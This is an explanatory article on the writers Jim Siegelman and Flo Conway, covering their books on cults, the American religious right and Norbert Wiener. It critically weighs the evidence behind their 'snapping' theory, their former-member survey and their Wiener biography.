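# Jim Siegelman: his books with Flo Conway on cults, the religious right and Norbert Wiener

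## Who is Jim Siegelman, and what connects his books with Flo Conway?

Jim Siegelman (born 1951) is an American writer who has written all his known books with Flo Conway (born 1941). *Snapping* (1978) is about cults and sudden changes of personality, *Holy Terror* (1982) is about the American religious right, and *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005) is a biography of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Their publisher, Hachette Book Group, describes them on its page *Flo Conway* as journalists who live in New York City.

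Conway and Siegelman see their biography of Norbert Wiener as continuous with the books on cults and television preachers that made their name, although he looks like an odd subject for them. In their biographical notice on the American Society for Cybernetics site, they describe the biography as a return to "the scientific foundations of their work" and name communication as their subject throughout. The notice is also the main source for their lives, but because it is their own account, its claims need checking against other records where those exist.

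### Education

Siegelman graduated from Harvard with honours in philosophy and was president of the Harvard Lampoon, the student humour magazine. Siegelman then did graduate study in philosophy, linguistics and semiotics (the study of signs and how they carry meaning) at Trinity College, Cambridge. *Lampoon Admits First Two Women* (1971), in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, confirms the Lampoon presidency and quotes Siegelman calling the election of two women to the staff, after 95 years without any, "inevitable". Earlier editors had read the magazine's constitution to mean that two executive boards in a row must approve any "radical change", and Siegelman's board was the second to approve this one. Five days later, the Crimson's *Lampoon Officers* (1971) named a successor and gave Siegelman's home town as Shaker Heights, Ohio.

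Only indirect evidence supports Siegelman's account of his year at Cambridge. He reports going there on a Fiske Fellowship, and The Harvard Crimson's *Two Fellowships for Non Scholarship Types* (1961) describes such an award, which sent one Harvard student to Trinity College, Cambridge, each year. The article shows that the fellowship existed, but it is not evidence of who held it in the 1970s.

Conway's training explains more about the books. She took a degree in journalism at the University of New Mexico and a master's at the University of Oregon, and worked at The Saturday Evening Post. At Oregon, according to the notice, she "pioneered the first interdisciplinary program in communication". A second notice, among the Cult Education Institute's *Past Board Members*, describes it only as "one of the first" and lists its subjects: social science, theoretical biology, systems theory (the study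 of how the parts of a whole act on one another) and cybernetics. So Conway had studied cybernetics, Wiener's field, before she wrote about cults. It is slightly unclear whether she finished a doctorate. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1982) credited her with a Ph.D., but her own notice mentions only doctoral candidacy, the stage before the dissertation. The notice is probably right, since authors rarely understate their degrees.

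### Cybernetics and the common thread

Cybernetics is the science of control and communication in animals and machines, which Wiener named in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* (2005) uses that case to explain feedback. A command signal sets the direction in which the gun should point. An instrument measures where the gun is pointing and converts the reading into an electrical signal. The system compares the two signals, and the difference drives the next movement. Suppose the command is 40 degrees of elevation and the barrel is at 37. The motor receives a signal worth three degrees and pushes the barrel up. The signal shrinks as the barrel rises and reaches zero at 40 degrees. The system can make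 this correction without anyone knowing in advance how stiff the bearings are. Wiener's larger point was that living things, including people, steer themselves in a similar way, by sensing the results of what they do.

In cybernetics, control and communication belong together. A gun guided by messages aims where they direct it, so anyone able to tamper with the messages could aim it elsewhere. Conway and Siegelman's work applies a similar idea to people. Its premise is roughly that whoever controls what people hear, and what response they get, may come to control much of what they think. *Snapping* is about this happening face to face in small groups. *Holy Terror* is about it happening to whole populations through broadcasting and the mail. *Dark Hero* is about Norbert Wiener, who first put communication and control into one theory.

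The step from guns to people is a fairly loose analogy. An engineer can state a gun's error in degrees, but nobody has a comparable number for a convert or a voter, who can also argue with the message or walk away. The theory can help researchers decide where to look for influence, but they need evidence about people to tell how strong it is. Conway and Siegelman say that their perspective rests on the "new communication sciences" and not on traditional psychology or sociology, so it is fair to ask what they use in place of those fields' methods for testing such claims.

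### Cults, deprogramming and a meeting in Washington

Conway and Siegelman use "cult" to mean a high-pressure religious, political or therapeutic group, but the word is contentious. ICSA's *Cultism*, a conference document from critics of such groups, defines a cult largely by its methods, as combining great devotion to a person, idea or thing with "unethically manipulative techniques of persuasion and control". J. Stillson Judah, a scholar of religion, gave a definition that did not accuse cults of manipulation in *Religious Cults and Government*, a February 1979 television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He described a cult as a religion outside the mainstream, usually short-lived, that arises in a period of cultural change to meet the needs of the time. Many scholars avoid the word and write "new religious movement" instead.

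Deprogramming means confronting members of a group to make them leave it. In the 1970s, deprogrammers, often hired by parents, commonly held the member by force first. The practice later softened, and a practitioner in The Minnesota Daily's *Cult awareness* describes voluntary interventions without physical restraint. In *Snapping*, Conway and Siegelman argued that people could undergo a sudden, drastic change of personality when joining or leaving a group, including when they left through deprogramming.

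The book came out in 1978. In November of that year, more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died by murder or suicide at Jonestown, the group's settlement in Guyana. The killing began with Leo Ryan, a congressman who had gone there to investigate. On 5 February 1979, Senator Bob Dole of Kansas presided over a crowded session on cults in the Senate Caucus Room. Conway and Siegelman say in their notice that they "testified in Washington at joint U. S. House-Senate hearings".

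The testimony is real, but the description of the occasion is too grand. In *Meeting a Starting Point in Understanding "New Religions," Dole Says* (1979), Dole told the room, "This proceeding is not a Congressional hearing," and added that it was not an investigation either. The official transcript is titled *Information Meeting on the Cult Phenomenon in the U.S* (U.S. Senate, 1979). Two senators and four representatives sponsored the meeting in their own names, and by Dole's count about nine senators and eighteen House members came and went. The grander wording is partly excusable, because the advance announcement, Office of Senator Bob Dole's *Dole to Sponsor Hearing on Cult Phenomenon* (1979), promised a "special informal hearing" with thirteen speakers, and Time's *Dire warnings, and First Amendment pleas* called it an "unofficial hearing".

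The testimony excerpts broadcast that evening included Conway but not Siegelman. The caption identified her as a "Sociologist", an odd label for someone who disclaims sociological frameworks. Conway told the panel that the issue was "a mental health problem with far-reaching medical, legal and social implications", not religion or personal belief. The distinction mattered because the First Amendment keeps the American government out of religious belief, so anyone who wanted the state to act had reason to describe the trouble as medical.

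Herbert Richardson of Harvard Divinity School immediately rejected the move and saw the proceedings as an attack on religious conversion itself. In the studio, Jeremiah Gutman, a board member of the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that people left these groups all the time, which is hard to reconcile with compulsion. Gutman was relying on Judah, whose national survey had found that 55 per cent of the Unification Church members questioned had belonged for only one year. As Judah admitted, the figure does not give a rate of departure, and a group that was recruiting fast would have a similar share of new members. Judah also thought deprogramming was probably the main reason people left, which further weakens Gutman's inference, because departures forced by outsiders are little evidence that members could leave on their own.

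The awards are harder to confirm. Conway and Siegelman say they received the Leo J. Ryan Award in March 2000. Lisa McPherson Trust's *The Leo J. Ryan Foundation Conference* records a conference held by the foundation on 17–19 March 2000, which fits that date, but does not mention the award. The foundation was a campaigning body. It was called CULTinfo until it took the congressman's name in 1999, according to Lisa McPherson Trust's *The Leo J. Ryan Conference*. Conway and Siegelman also once sat on the board of the Cult Education Institute. An award from the foundation is a sign of standing among opponents of cults, but weak evidence about the quality of the research. Conway and Siegelman also report recognition from the National Mental Health Association and the International Communication Association, but there is only their word for it, and they give no year or prize name. They are more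 specific about an honourable mention for the Italian edition of the Wiener biography, in the Premio Letterario Serono of May 2006.

### *Holy Terror*

Conway and Siegelman's next book, *Holy Terror* (1982), moved from cult recruiters, who work in person on one individual at a time, to persuasion at a distance. It criticised Protestant preachers and conservative organisers who had joined forces in the late 1970s. Conway and Siegelman travelled the country interviewing people on several sides, including members of Congress whom the movement had tried to unseat and "born-again" Christians who were appalled by its politics. They also interviewed people who said that repressive churches had damaged them mentally, which connects the book to *Snapping*.

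Conway and Siegelman wrote about the religious right's methods as much as its doctrine. Satellites could feed a preacher's programme to cable systems across the country, and computers could store lists of sympathisers and address a letter to each of them. Local networks could then turn viewers and donors into campaign workers and voters. Together, they argued, these methods gave a small leadership the means to manipulate vast numbers of people. They also warned that ethics in communication were breaking down well beyond the religious right. Kirkus Reviews quoted one of their warnings: "Very soon we may be living in an America reborn of total propaganda".

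In the autumn of 1978, Richard Viguerie, the leading direct-mail fund-raiser on the right, had three hundred employees on three floors of an office building in Falls Church, Virginia, according to Moriyama's *Empire of Direct Mail* (2023). Jerry Falwell, the Baptist preacher who founded the Moral Majority to bring conservative Christians into politics, ran a religious operation worth $60 million a year, according to a press profile of about 1981 in the Reagan Library. For one campaign against abortion, homosexuality and pornography, his organisation sent out or advertised fifty million "ballots" asking for people's opinions. Staff were to enter the answers in a computer and forward the results to Congress and the Supreme Court, according to a profile reprinted in Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*. A mailing of this kind is closer to feedback in Wiener's sense than most things in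 politics, because the sender can use the replies to decide who gets the next letter and what to put in it.

Viguerie later agreed that direct mail was important, though not that it was a menace. Viguerie (2004) calls it the conservatives' "secret weapon", a way round mass media that they believed liberals controlled, and says that liberals took no serious notice until it was too late. As a direct-mail entrepreneur, he had good reason to think direct mail decisive, so his account is better evidence of what the organisers intended than of what they achieved. Falwell also reached some of his audience through the ordinary press, where opponents could answer. In a fund-raising letter of May 1983, quoted in Facing South's *The Appeal of the New Right* (1984), he boasted of talk shows and of meetings with the editorial boards of the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post.

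The Kirkus reviewer was hard on the book, but granted that Conway and Siegelman knew their communication science and valued the book as a store of information on organisers such as Paul Weyrich and the minister Tim LaHaye. The reviewer objected to how they explained the Christian right's propaganda, through "models" taken from Hitler, Lenin and Mao, and to their claim of a worldwide "spiritual imperialism" that ran from an Orthodox Jewish party in Israel to the Afrikaner Resistance Movement in South Africa. The reviewer did not think it absurd to see common ground among such movements, but found that Conway and Siegelman did not understand where it came from, and judged the book "too long on dramatic flourishes and too short on hard analysis". This is a criticism of their method, because studying channels and techniques can show how a message travels but offers much less on why millions of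 people were ready to welcome it, which is a question about history and belief.

### Were they first?

In their notice Conway and Siegelman say that they "were the first to expose the messages and machinery" of the religious right, while it was "still in its infancy". Others had been describing much of that machinery in print for years. Moriyama cites two long articles on Viguerie's business from the autumn of 1978, by Nick Kotz in the Atlantic and by Rich Jaroslovsky on the front page of the Wall Street Journal. George Meany, the trade union leader, was already complaining in the 1970s of right-wing activists schooled in mass psychology and propaganda. Viguerie raised money for conservative causes of all kinds, so exposing his business was arguably not the same as exposing the *religious* right, but the profile of Falwell from about 1981 covers both the broadcasting and the mail. By then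 the Moral Majority was two years old and claiming a share in Ronald Reagan's election.

Jeffrey Hadden and Charles Swann had also published *Prime Time Preachers*, a book-length study of religious television, in 1981, before *Holy Terror* appeared. They looked up the ratings, which put Falwell's television audience at roughly one and a half million, while popular estimates ran to the tens of millions. A preacher with that many loyal viewers and a good mailing list can still raise a great deal of money and swing a close election, but this is far from the total propaganda that *Holy Terror* describes. Soon afterwards, a Kirkus Reviews notice of a rival book, Perry Deane Young's *God's Bullies*, listed *Holy Terror* among "other previous exposes" of the same people.

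It would be easier to defend the smaller claim that Conway and Siegelman were early in treating television, mail and local organising as one coordinated system and in giving that system a whole book, but they still make the larger claim. Stillpoint Press, the small publishing company they own, which issued the second edition of *Snapping* in 1995, reissued *Holy Terror* in October 2024. The announcement for the new edition describes them as "the first investigative journalists to expose" the movement. The words "investigative journalists" would exclude Hadden, a sociologist, but not Kotz and Jaroslovsky, who were reporters. In a new preface, Conway and Siegelman write that "the fires of Holy Terror have not abated", and the announcement adds that much of what they foresaw has happened. The 1982 warning was so broad, and included so few dates and measures, that it is hard to say what would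 have counted against it.

### The turn to Wiener

Conway and Siegelman published no new book for more than twenty years after *Holy Terror*. They have described *Dark Hero* as "eight years in the making and a dozen more in the planning". It came out in 2005, so they would have had the idea in about 1985, just after the paperback of *Holy Terror*, and started work in about 1997. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who disliked the book, could only suppose that they had chosen a half-forgotten mathematician out of virtue. Conway's years at Oregon suggest a plainer reason. She had learned cybernetics as a student, and the two of them had used Wiener's vocabulary to write about cults and then television preachers.

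## What is "snapping", and did the evidence support it?

In *Snapping: America's Epidemic of Sudden Personality Change* (Lippincott; reprinted by Dell in 1979), Conway and Siegelman applied the idea of control through communication to religious conversion. They interviewed former cult members, deprogrammers and neuroscientists, and concluded that a group could transform a recruit's personality by manipulating the information they received. They thought the same thing happened in politics. One of their examples was Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who joined her radical kidnappers.

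### From recruitment to information disease

The process begins when the group takes the recruit to an unfamiliar place, away from friends and family. The recruit eats less protein and sleeps less than usual, and organisers fill the days with emotional activities and scripted, childlike socialising. This is supposed to leave the recruit less able to cope with the barrage of radical ideas that follows, and there is no time to think the ideas over or check them. The recruit tries and fails to make sense of it all. The strain builds to a crisis, which ends when the recruit accepts the whole belief system at once.

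Siegelman described the moment of snapping to the Washington meeting of February 1979, in testimony quoted by Rudin in *The Cult Phenomenon*. In most cults, he said, there was "a single moment of conversion and transformation", which the group brought on through a ritual or a therapeutic technique. The book calls the experience "not so much a peak as a precipice". It leaves people confused and very open to suggestion. The group then has them chant, meditate or speak in tongues, which prolongs the effect and stifles any doubts. Conway and Siegelman argued that doing this for weeks or months altered pathways in the brain, and they called the lasting disturbance of thought and feeling "information disease".

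Conway and Siegelman did not think that plain "brainwashing" could explain such conversions. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word in 1950 when writing about Communist China, and others soon applied it to prisoners of the Korean War, whose captors controlled their bodies as well as what they heard. Most recruits to American groups in the 1970s had come voluntarily, often to a dinner or a weekend workshop. A theory based on information overload could explain their conversions without physical confinement. But overload can't be seen and is harder to verify than confinement, so the theory needs more evidence than the one it replaced.

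Conway and Siegelman also used "snapping" to describe both joining a group and leaving it through deprogramming, so suddenness cannot be what makes a change unhealthy. They could answer that the harm comes from the chanting and meditation afterwards, but then that routine would matter more than the sudden change the book is named after.

### Information theory and the mathematics of sudden change

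In a Harvard Crimson review also titled *Snapping*, Fried (1978) wrote that Conway and Siegelman had drawn on cybernetics, information theory and the catastrophe theory of the French mathematician René Thom. Fried thought they had "almost produced a brilliant and illuminating work" but had spoiled it by assuming from the start that mystical experience was delusion and that nobody should submit to anything larger than the self.

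Catastrophe theory describes how a smooth change in conditions can produce a jump in behaviour. Let x stand for a person's commitment to a group (negative for an outsider, positive for a believer) and b for the pressure to join, and suppose that commitment always settles at a stable solution of

x³ − 3x = b

With no pressure (b = 0), an outsider sits at about x = −1.7, and raising b to 1 moves the outsider only to about −1.5. At b = 2 the outsider is at −1. A small further increase makes that position disappear, and x jumps to about 2, turning the outsider into a firm believer. Taking the pressure off does not reverse this, because at b = 0 the convert is still at about 1.7. The convert drops back only when opposing pressure takes b below −2.

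The equation is appealing because its curve includes a sudden jump, and deprogramming can be represented as a large push back. But to explain conversions with it, a researcher would have to decide what x and b are in a real person, measure both in the days around a conversion, and show that the jump happens where the equation predicts. Conway and Siegelman later ran a survey, but they collected hours of ritual, symptoms and recovery times, which cannot be used to test the equation. Without measurements, the equation could fit a gradual conversion just as well, because if the 3 becomes zero or a negative number, the jump disappears and x changes smoothly.

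The book's use of information theory has a similar problem. In the technical sense, a message carries less information the more predictable it is. A first weekend of strange doctrine may carry plenty, but constant repetition of doctrine, which Rudin lists among the groups' techniques, carries very little, and hours of the same chant carry even less. "Overload" must therefore mean something looser, such as exhausted attention. That may well happen to people, but the technical measure of information does not help to explain it. Both theories function in *Snapping* as analogies for how a mind might change abruptly under steady pressure, which is a reasonable idea to test.

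Clinicians also supported the idea of overload. Collins (1982) interviewed several for the New York Times article *The Psychology of the Cult Experience*. John Clark, a Harvard psychiatrist who with colleagues had treated and studied more than 500 current and former cult members, thought that constant personal attention overloaded a recruit's capacity to process information. He said that the effects of destructive conversions amounted "in some respects" to "a new disease". Clark and Stanley Cath, a psychoanalyst at Tufts who had seen 60 former members, also noticed that the effects resembled disorders of the brain's temporal lobe. They based the comparison on symptoms such as humourlessness and compulsive attention to detail, which many people with healthy temporal lobes also have.

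### The survey of former members

Conway and Siegelman published their figures in Science Digest in January 1982, in "Information Disease: Have the Cults Created a New Mental Illness?" A fuller report, written with Carl Carmichael and John Coggins, appeared in a journal on new religious movements in 1986 and covered 426 former members of 48 groups. The researchers found people by the "snowball" method, in which each respondent suggests others, and many of the respondents had ties to organisations that worried parents had set up.

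The questions covered life in the group, symptoms after leaving and the time it took to recover. Respondents had spent an average of 55 hours a week in rituals, lectures and other devotional activity. About a fifth reported physical punishment. In the 1982 figures, 52 per cent had experienced "floating", or slipping into trance-like states without intending to. Forty per cent had recurring nightmares about the group, 35 per cent could not stop the mental rhythm of chanting or meditation, and 21 per cent had lost some memory. Fourteen per cent had hallucinations or delusions, and 21 per cent reported suicidal or self-destructive tendencies.

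Conway and Siegelman drew two conclusions about cause. People who had spent more hours a week in ritual and indoctrination reported more long-term effects, which looks like a dose-response relationship. They also found that most of the damage seemed to occur in the first few months. A survey done afterwards would most naturally show this by finding that people who left early were about as troubled as people who stayed for years. That result would fit a sudden injury at the start, but it would fit equally well with troubles that people had brought with them or that came from the upheaval of leaving.

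They also claimed that people who had been deprogrammed took 14 months to recover on average, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported less than half as many long-term effects.

### Why the sample cannot give a rate of harm

*Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement* (Langone and Kropveld, 2013) says that the survey drew on the network of families, former members and deprogrammers who opposed cults. Both men spent decades in that network, so they had no motive to belittle it. Seventy per cent of the respondents had left through deprogramming. The share in the 1982 article was 61 per cent, and most of those people had first been abducted. Deprogramming was not a common way out. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) cites a count of 397 coercive deprogrammings of Unification Church members between 1973 and mid-1986.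 The church was claiming 37,000 American members in the late 1970s. Even if the real number was a tenth of that, and allowing for uncounted deprogrammings, most people who left must have done so in some other way.

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people studied are not typical of those the conclusion is about, and it can be large. Suppose that 1,000 people leave a group and 100 of them, or 10 per cent, have lasting symptoms. Half of those 100 contact a support network because they want help, but only one in twenty of the other 900 does. The network now contains 50 people with symptoms and 45 without, so a survey of it will find symptoms in 53 per cent. The survey would give the same result if 53 per cent of everyone who left had symptoms and all were equally likely to make contact. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from the answers alone, and recruiting more people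 from the same network does not help.

The bias may not all run in one direction. The most damaged people may be too ill or isolated for a researcher to find, and the survey included no current members. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so nobody can correct for them.

The comparison of recovery times is even weaker. Langone and Kropveld estimated that deprogramming worked about 60 per cent of the time, and a survey of former members leaves out everyone who went back to the group after a failed attempt. People who were successfully deprogrammed were already in the network when they left, whether or not they felt ill, while someone who walked out alone and felt fine after three months had little reason to join it. The walk-aways in the survey are therefore likely to be the ones who had a hard time, which may explain their 24-month recovery time more than any benefit of deprogramming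 does.

The Unification Church alone supplied 44 per cent of the sample. Langone and Kropveld think that recruitment to that church, particularly to its centre at Booneville in California, became a template for "the" cult experience. Recruits went from a casual meeting to a dinner, a weekend workshop and then longer workshops, a sequence that closely resembles the process in *Snapping*. Other groups recruited differently, so a theory that fits Booneville may explain little about them.

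Langone and Kropveld also describe how the movement's beliefs reinforced one another. Activists held that cults brainwashed young people and that deprogramming freed them. The people it freed were grateful and said they had been brainwashed, which seemed to prove the activists right. In the late 1970s Langone told a group of parents about an informal survey in which a third of some 60 former Unification Church members had left on their own. Several parents objected that nobody leaves a cult without deprogramming.

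### The argument over the numbers

In the first published reanalysis of the figures, *The Conway and Siegelman claims against religious cults*, the social psychologist Brock Kilbourne (1983) found "no support" for Conway and Siegelman's conclusions and thought that some of the numbers suggested a benefit from membership. Maher and Langone (1985), in *Kilbourne on Conway and Siegelman*, answered that Kilbourne's statistics were faulty and that no conclusion could be drawn from them, but conceded that Conway and Siegelman had not done a proper statistical analysis either. Langone worked for the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of cults, which makes the concession somewhat more credible. Kilbourne (1986) defended the 1983 findings in *A reply to Maher and Langone's statistical critique of Kilbourne*.

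Lewis and Bromley (1987), in *The cult withdrawal syndrome*, asked whether researchers had blamed life in the group for symptoms caused by how people left it. Being abducted, then confined and argued with for days, could plausibly give anyone nightmares. They also objected that this kind of research relied mostly on deprogrammed people, that some researchers were hostile to the groups, and that some subjects were in therapy at the time.

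This is a good objection, but it conflicts with Conway and Siegelman's own data. If deprogramming caused the symptoms, people who went through it should have been worse off than the rest, but Conway and Siegelman reported that they were much better off. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the walk-aways in the sample, who left without deprogramming, were probably unusually troubled. A fair test would need walk-aways from outside the network.

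Lee Kirkpatrick reanalysed the data in 1988. He found numerous errors in Kilbourne's work, including unsuitable measures of correlation, and reported that the right methods gave the opposite result, a link between membership and worse effects, as Conway and Siegelman had said. His correction supports their reading of the data, but it doesn't resolve the problem with how they found their respondents. Maher and Langone's modest position, that the analysis on offer proved very little, probably holds up best.

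In the early 1990s, Langone reported a survey of his own. It used a similar snowball method but reached a very different group of people.

| | Conway, Siegelman and colleagues | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members | 426 | 308 (301 in one table) |
| Groups | 48 | 101 |
| From the five largest groups | 76% | 33% |
| From the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Left through deprogramming | 70% | 13% |
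| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Sixty per cent of Langone's respondents had left without outside intervention, and another 9 per cent had been thrown out. Even so, 88 per cent called their group harmful or very harmful. It is hard to attribute all of these opinions to deprogramming when so few respondents had gone through it. But the two surveys covered different things, and considering a group harmful is different from having symptoms.

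Langone's respondents were also a selected group. Two-thirds of them knew other former members who had never sought help, an average of 28 each, or about 5,500 people in all. Some respondents must have counted the same people, but on these figures the survey reached perhaps one in twenty of the former members in their own circles. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults* describes a more modest use of the same data, a questionnaire called the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, which measures how a group treats its members and does not depend on knowing how common harm is.

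### Harm, cause and illness

Some groups certainly harmed some of their members. Respondents in both surveys and patients in several clinics reported it. The more serious doubt is whether to believe former members. In 1979 Bromley and two colleagues argued that the purpose of "atrocity stories" was to move the public to act, whether or not they were true, and many sociologists of religion went on to ignore such accounts altogether. Kent and Swanson think this was a serious mistake. They examined two court cases that set former members against current ones, and found that most of what the former members said was credible while the current members often lied. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and Kent has long taken part in this dispute, but he and Swanson sensibly advise checking both kinds of witness.

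They also report a case that shows why statements made after deprogramming need checking. In 1975, after three nights of deprogramming, 19-year-old Linda Epstein signed a statement saying she would have killed her parents if the Hare Krishna leaders had ordered it. She rejoined the movement that December and said she had signed under duress.

No one knows how common harm is. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter asked 66 former Unification Church members about their time in the church. 89 per cent said they had got something positive from it, but 53 per cent thought current members should leave. Both answers can be honest, which makes any single rate of "harm" seem rather artificial.

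Cause is much harder to establish. The sociologist Robert Balch pointed out in 1985 that a causal claim requires evidence that two things are linked, that the cause came first, and that the link remains when other influences are held constant. He found that studies of cults almost never met all three conditions. Conway and Siegelman had evidence of a link but no measurements from before people joined, which are nearly impossible to get because nobody knows in advance who will join.

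Some indirect evidence counts against the idea that recruits were simply disturbed to begin with. Across several studies, about a third of members had had counselling before joining, about the same as in one comparison group of young people outside cults. Some evidence also suggests that groups change their members. In 1988 Flavil Yeakley reported giving a personality questionnaire to 835 members of the Boston Church of Christ, who answered it as they were, as they remembered being before conversion, and as they expected to be in five years. Their answers converged on the leader's personality type, while those of people in mainstream churches did not converge. But memories and expectations are weak evidence, and gradual change over years is nearly the opposite of the sudden change that "snapping" describes.

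Ordinary explanations also compete with the theory. Two years of bad sleep, beatings and lost contact with friends are enough to explain a person's nightmares without the theory's claims about information. By the early 1980s even critics of cults were moving away from the idea that cults used an irresistible technique. Langone and Kropveld describe a shift towards explaining conversion as an interaction between a person with particular needs and a manipulative setting. The more careful work on both sides has tended to settle on this view, which leaves open how much each part contributes.

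Information disease is a further claim, because it requires a condition that doctors can distinguish from those they already know. Conway and Siegelman had no comparison group, such as people leaving a marriage, an army or a strict religious order, so they could not tell whether the symptoms on their list were specific to cults. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Thomas Ungerleider and David Wellisch tested and interviewed 50 members and former members and found no mental illness "in the legal sense". That is a lenient standard, and many of the members had agreed to take part because the findings might help them in court. Robert Jay Lifton, the Yale psychiatrist who had studied Chinese thought reform, thought cults were dangerous, but he told Collins that "the answer may not be psychiatric at all".

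Psychiatrists never adopted information disease as a diagnosis. The closest entry in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5 (2013), is among the less sharply defined dissociative disorders. It describes a disturbance of identity after "prolonged and intense coercive persuasion", with examples including recruitment by cults, torture and long political imprisonment. The entry supports Conway and Siegelman's belief that such pressure can damage a person's sense of self. But it requires prolonged pressure and doesn't mention information overload or a single moment of change. It also groups cults with physical captivity, which their theory was meant to work without.

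## What does "Dark Hero of the Information Age" add to the story of Norbert Wiener, and how reliable is it?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) grew up in Massachusetts as a famous child prodigy. His father Leo, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, taught him at home and sent him to Tufts at 11. Wiener took a mathematics degree there at 14 and a Harvard doctorate at 18, studied in Europe, and in 1919 joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he stayed for the rest of his life. In the 1920s he worked out the probabilities of the paths a particle can follow when molecules jostle it. During the Second World War he used related mathematics to predict the flight of enemy aircraft. *Cybernetics* (1948) made him famous a second time. By then he had refused to do further military research, and he spent much of his remaining life warning the public about the machines he had helped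 to make possible. He died in Stockholm the day after arriving to lecture.

### What was new in the book

Wiener had told much of this himself in two autobiographies, *Ex-Prodigy* (1953) and *I Am a Mathematician* (1956). Steve Heims published a joint biography of Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann in 1980, and Pesi Masani, a mathematician who had worked with Wiener, published another biography in 1990. The physicist Freeman Dyson compared both books with *Dark Hero* in "The Tragic Tale of a Genius" (2005), a review for The New York Review of Books. He thought Heims had covered the politics and Masani the mathematics, and that Masani's was the best work of scholarship of the three. Conway and Siegelman added an account of Wiener's private life.

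They could do so because Wiener's widow, Margaret, had died in 1989. His daughters, Barbara and Peggy, who had not been on speaking terms with her, gave Conway and Siegelman interviews and free access to the family's papers. The pair also interviewed Wiener's surviving colleagues and, according to the publisher's jacket text, used newly declassified FBI and CIA documents. The mathematician Philip Davis was a student in Cambridge, Massachusetts, during the McCarthy years and knew several scientists who had been through the anti-communist investigations. In *The Inner Turbulence of Genius*, Davis (2005) says he had not realised that Wiener was another until he read the two chapters on the subject in *Dark Hero*.

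The book's reliance on the daughters is a weakness, though. Wiener's niece Hope Franklin O'Neill, who had spent much time in the household, complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Conway and Siegelman had contacted none of his three living nieces. She also thought they had quoted too few of Wiener's more distinguished younger colleagues. The weakness matters most for the book's portrayal of Margaret, since the main witnesses against her were daughters who had cut her off, and Conway and Siegelman did not seek out relatives who might have defended her.

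### The prodigy and his moods

Conway and Siegelman argue that being pushed hard as a child and having manic depression (now usually called bipolar disorder) shaped how Wiener behaved as an adult. The evidence about his childhood is good, because much of it comes from Wiener. In *Ex-Prodigy* he described lessons that were pleasant until his first mistake, when his father, Leo, turned into "the avenger of the blood". Leo also told newspapers that his son was not unusually gifted and owed everything to his training. Wiener concluded that his failures were his own but his successes were his father's.

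*Dark Hero* is also convincing about Wiener's moods. He sank into depressions that could last for months, then came out of them restless and full of ideas. But nobody can diagnose a man with much confidence decades after his death. Dyson thought a modern psychiatrist would probably have called Wiener manic-depressive, and left open whether the cause was Leo's teaching or heredity. Davis wondered instead whether Wiener had Asperger's syndrome.

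The bigger difficulty is using Wiener's temperament to explain particular decisions. According to Ranulph Glanville, a cybernetician who reviewed the book, "Dark Hero of the Information Age" argues that Wiener's fear of his own invention grew partly out of personal slights, such as the army's choice of a Bell Laboratories gun-control system over the one he had designed with the engineer Julian Bigelow. This may explain some of his bitterness, but Wiener also gave reasons for refusing military work, beginning with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists with much happier childhoods found those reasons persuasive, so his moods are not needed to explain why he held his beliefs, though they might explain how angrily he acted on them.

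The mathematician Steven Krantz (2007), reviewing the book for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, objected that Conway and Siegelman set out to show that Wiener was "in essence, crazy", when he was also a dedicated scholar and an inspiring teacher. Glanville found the book more balanced than Krantz did. He took from it that Leo's harsh regime had also given Wiener the languages and wide reading he needed to connect one science with another.

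### The break with McCulloch

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts had written a founding paper on how networks of nerve cells could carry out logic. In 1951 McCulloch gave up his post in Chicago to work at MIT, where Wiener had persuaded the electronics laboratory to take up the study of the nervous system. Pitts and Jerome Lettvin, a psychiatrist turned physiologist, joined him there. Wiener, who had become a second father to Pitts, then cut off the whole group without warning, and McCulloch never learned why.

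Conway and Siegelman blame Margaret. In their account, she told Wiener over dinner in Mexico that young men of McCulloch's group had seduced Barbara years earlier, when she was a teenager staying at McCulloch's house. Wiener believed her without trying to check the story and ended all contact. According to Brown's (2006) review in Physics Today, Conway and Siegelman say that Margaret hated McCulloch's drinking, liberal politics and freewheeling life, and feared that his company would worsen her husband's depressions.

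There is no real doubt that the break happened. In *Jerome Lettvin*, an autobiographical chapter published seven years before the biography, Lettvin (1998) recalls a registered letter that Wiener sent from Mexico City to Jerome Wiesner at MIT, breaking with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin for good. Lettvin dates the letter to 1952, but the reviewers of *Dark Hero* put the break in 1951. Dyson says the letter went to the president of MIT. Wiesner held that post only later, so Lettvin and Dyson are probably describing the same letter.

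What Margaret said is much less certain. Arturo Rosenblueth, the physiologist who was Wiener's friend and host in Mexico, told the story to Lettvin and others about ten years after the event, and Lettvin told it to Conway and Siegelman. Rosenblueth died in 1970, and Margaret never spoke to Conway or Siegelman. So the book's account of the dinner depends on Rosenblueth's memory, as relayed by Lettvin. Lettvin's own memory was imperfect. In his chapter, he names the host as "Arturo Rosenblith", apparently confusing Rosenblueth with Walter Rosenblith, who ran a separate group at MIT. He also calls the story "shameful" and declines to tell it.

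Lettvin later told Conway and Siegelman that the accusation was a lie. He knew his own conduct, but he belonged to the group that Margaret was supposed to have accused, and would presumably have denied it whether or not it was true. Barbara was in a better position to know, and she wanted Conway and Siegelman to tell the whole story. After reading their evidence, Dyson wrote that the accusation "had no basis in fact".

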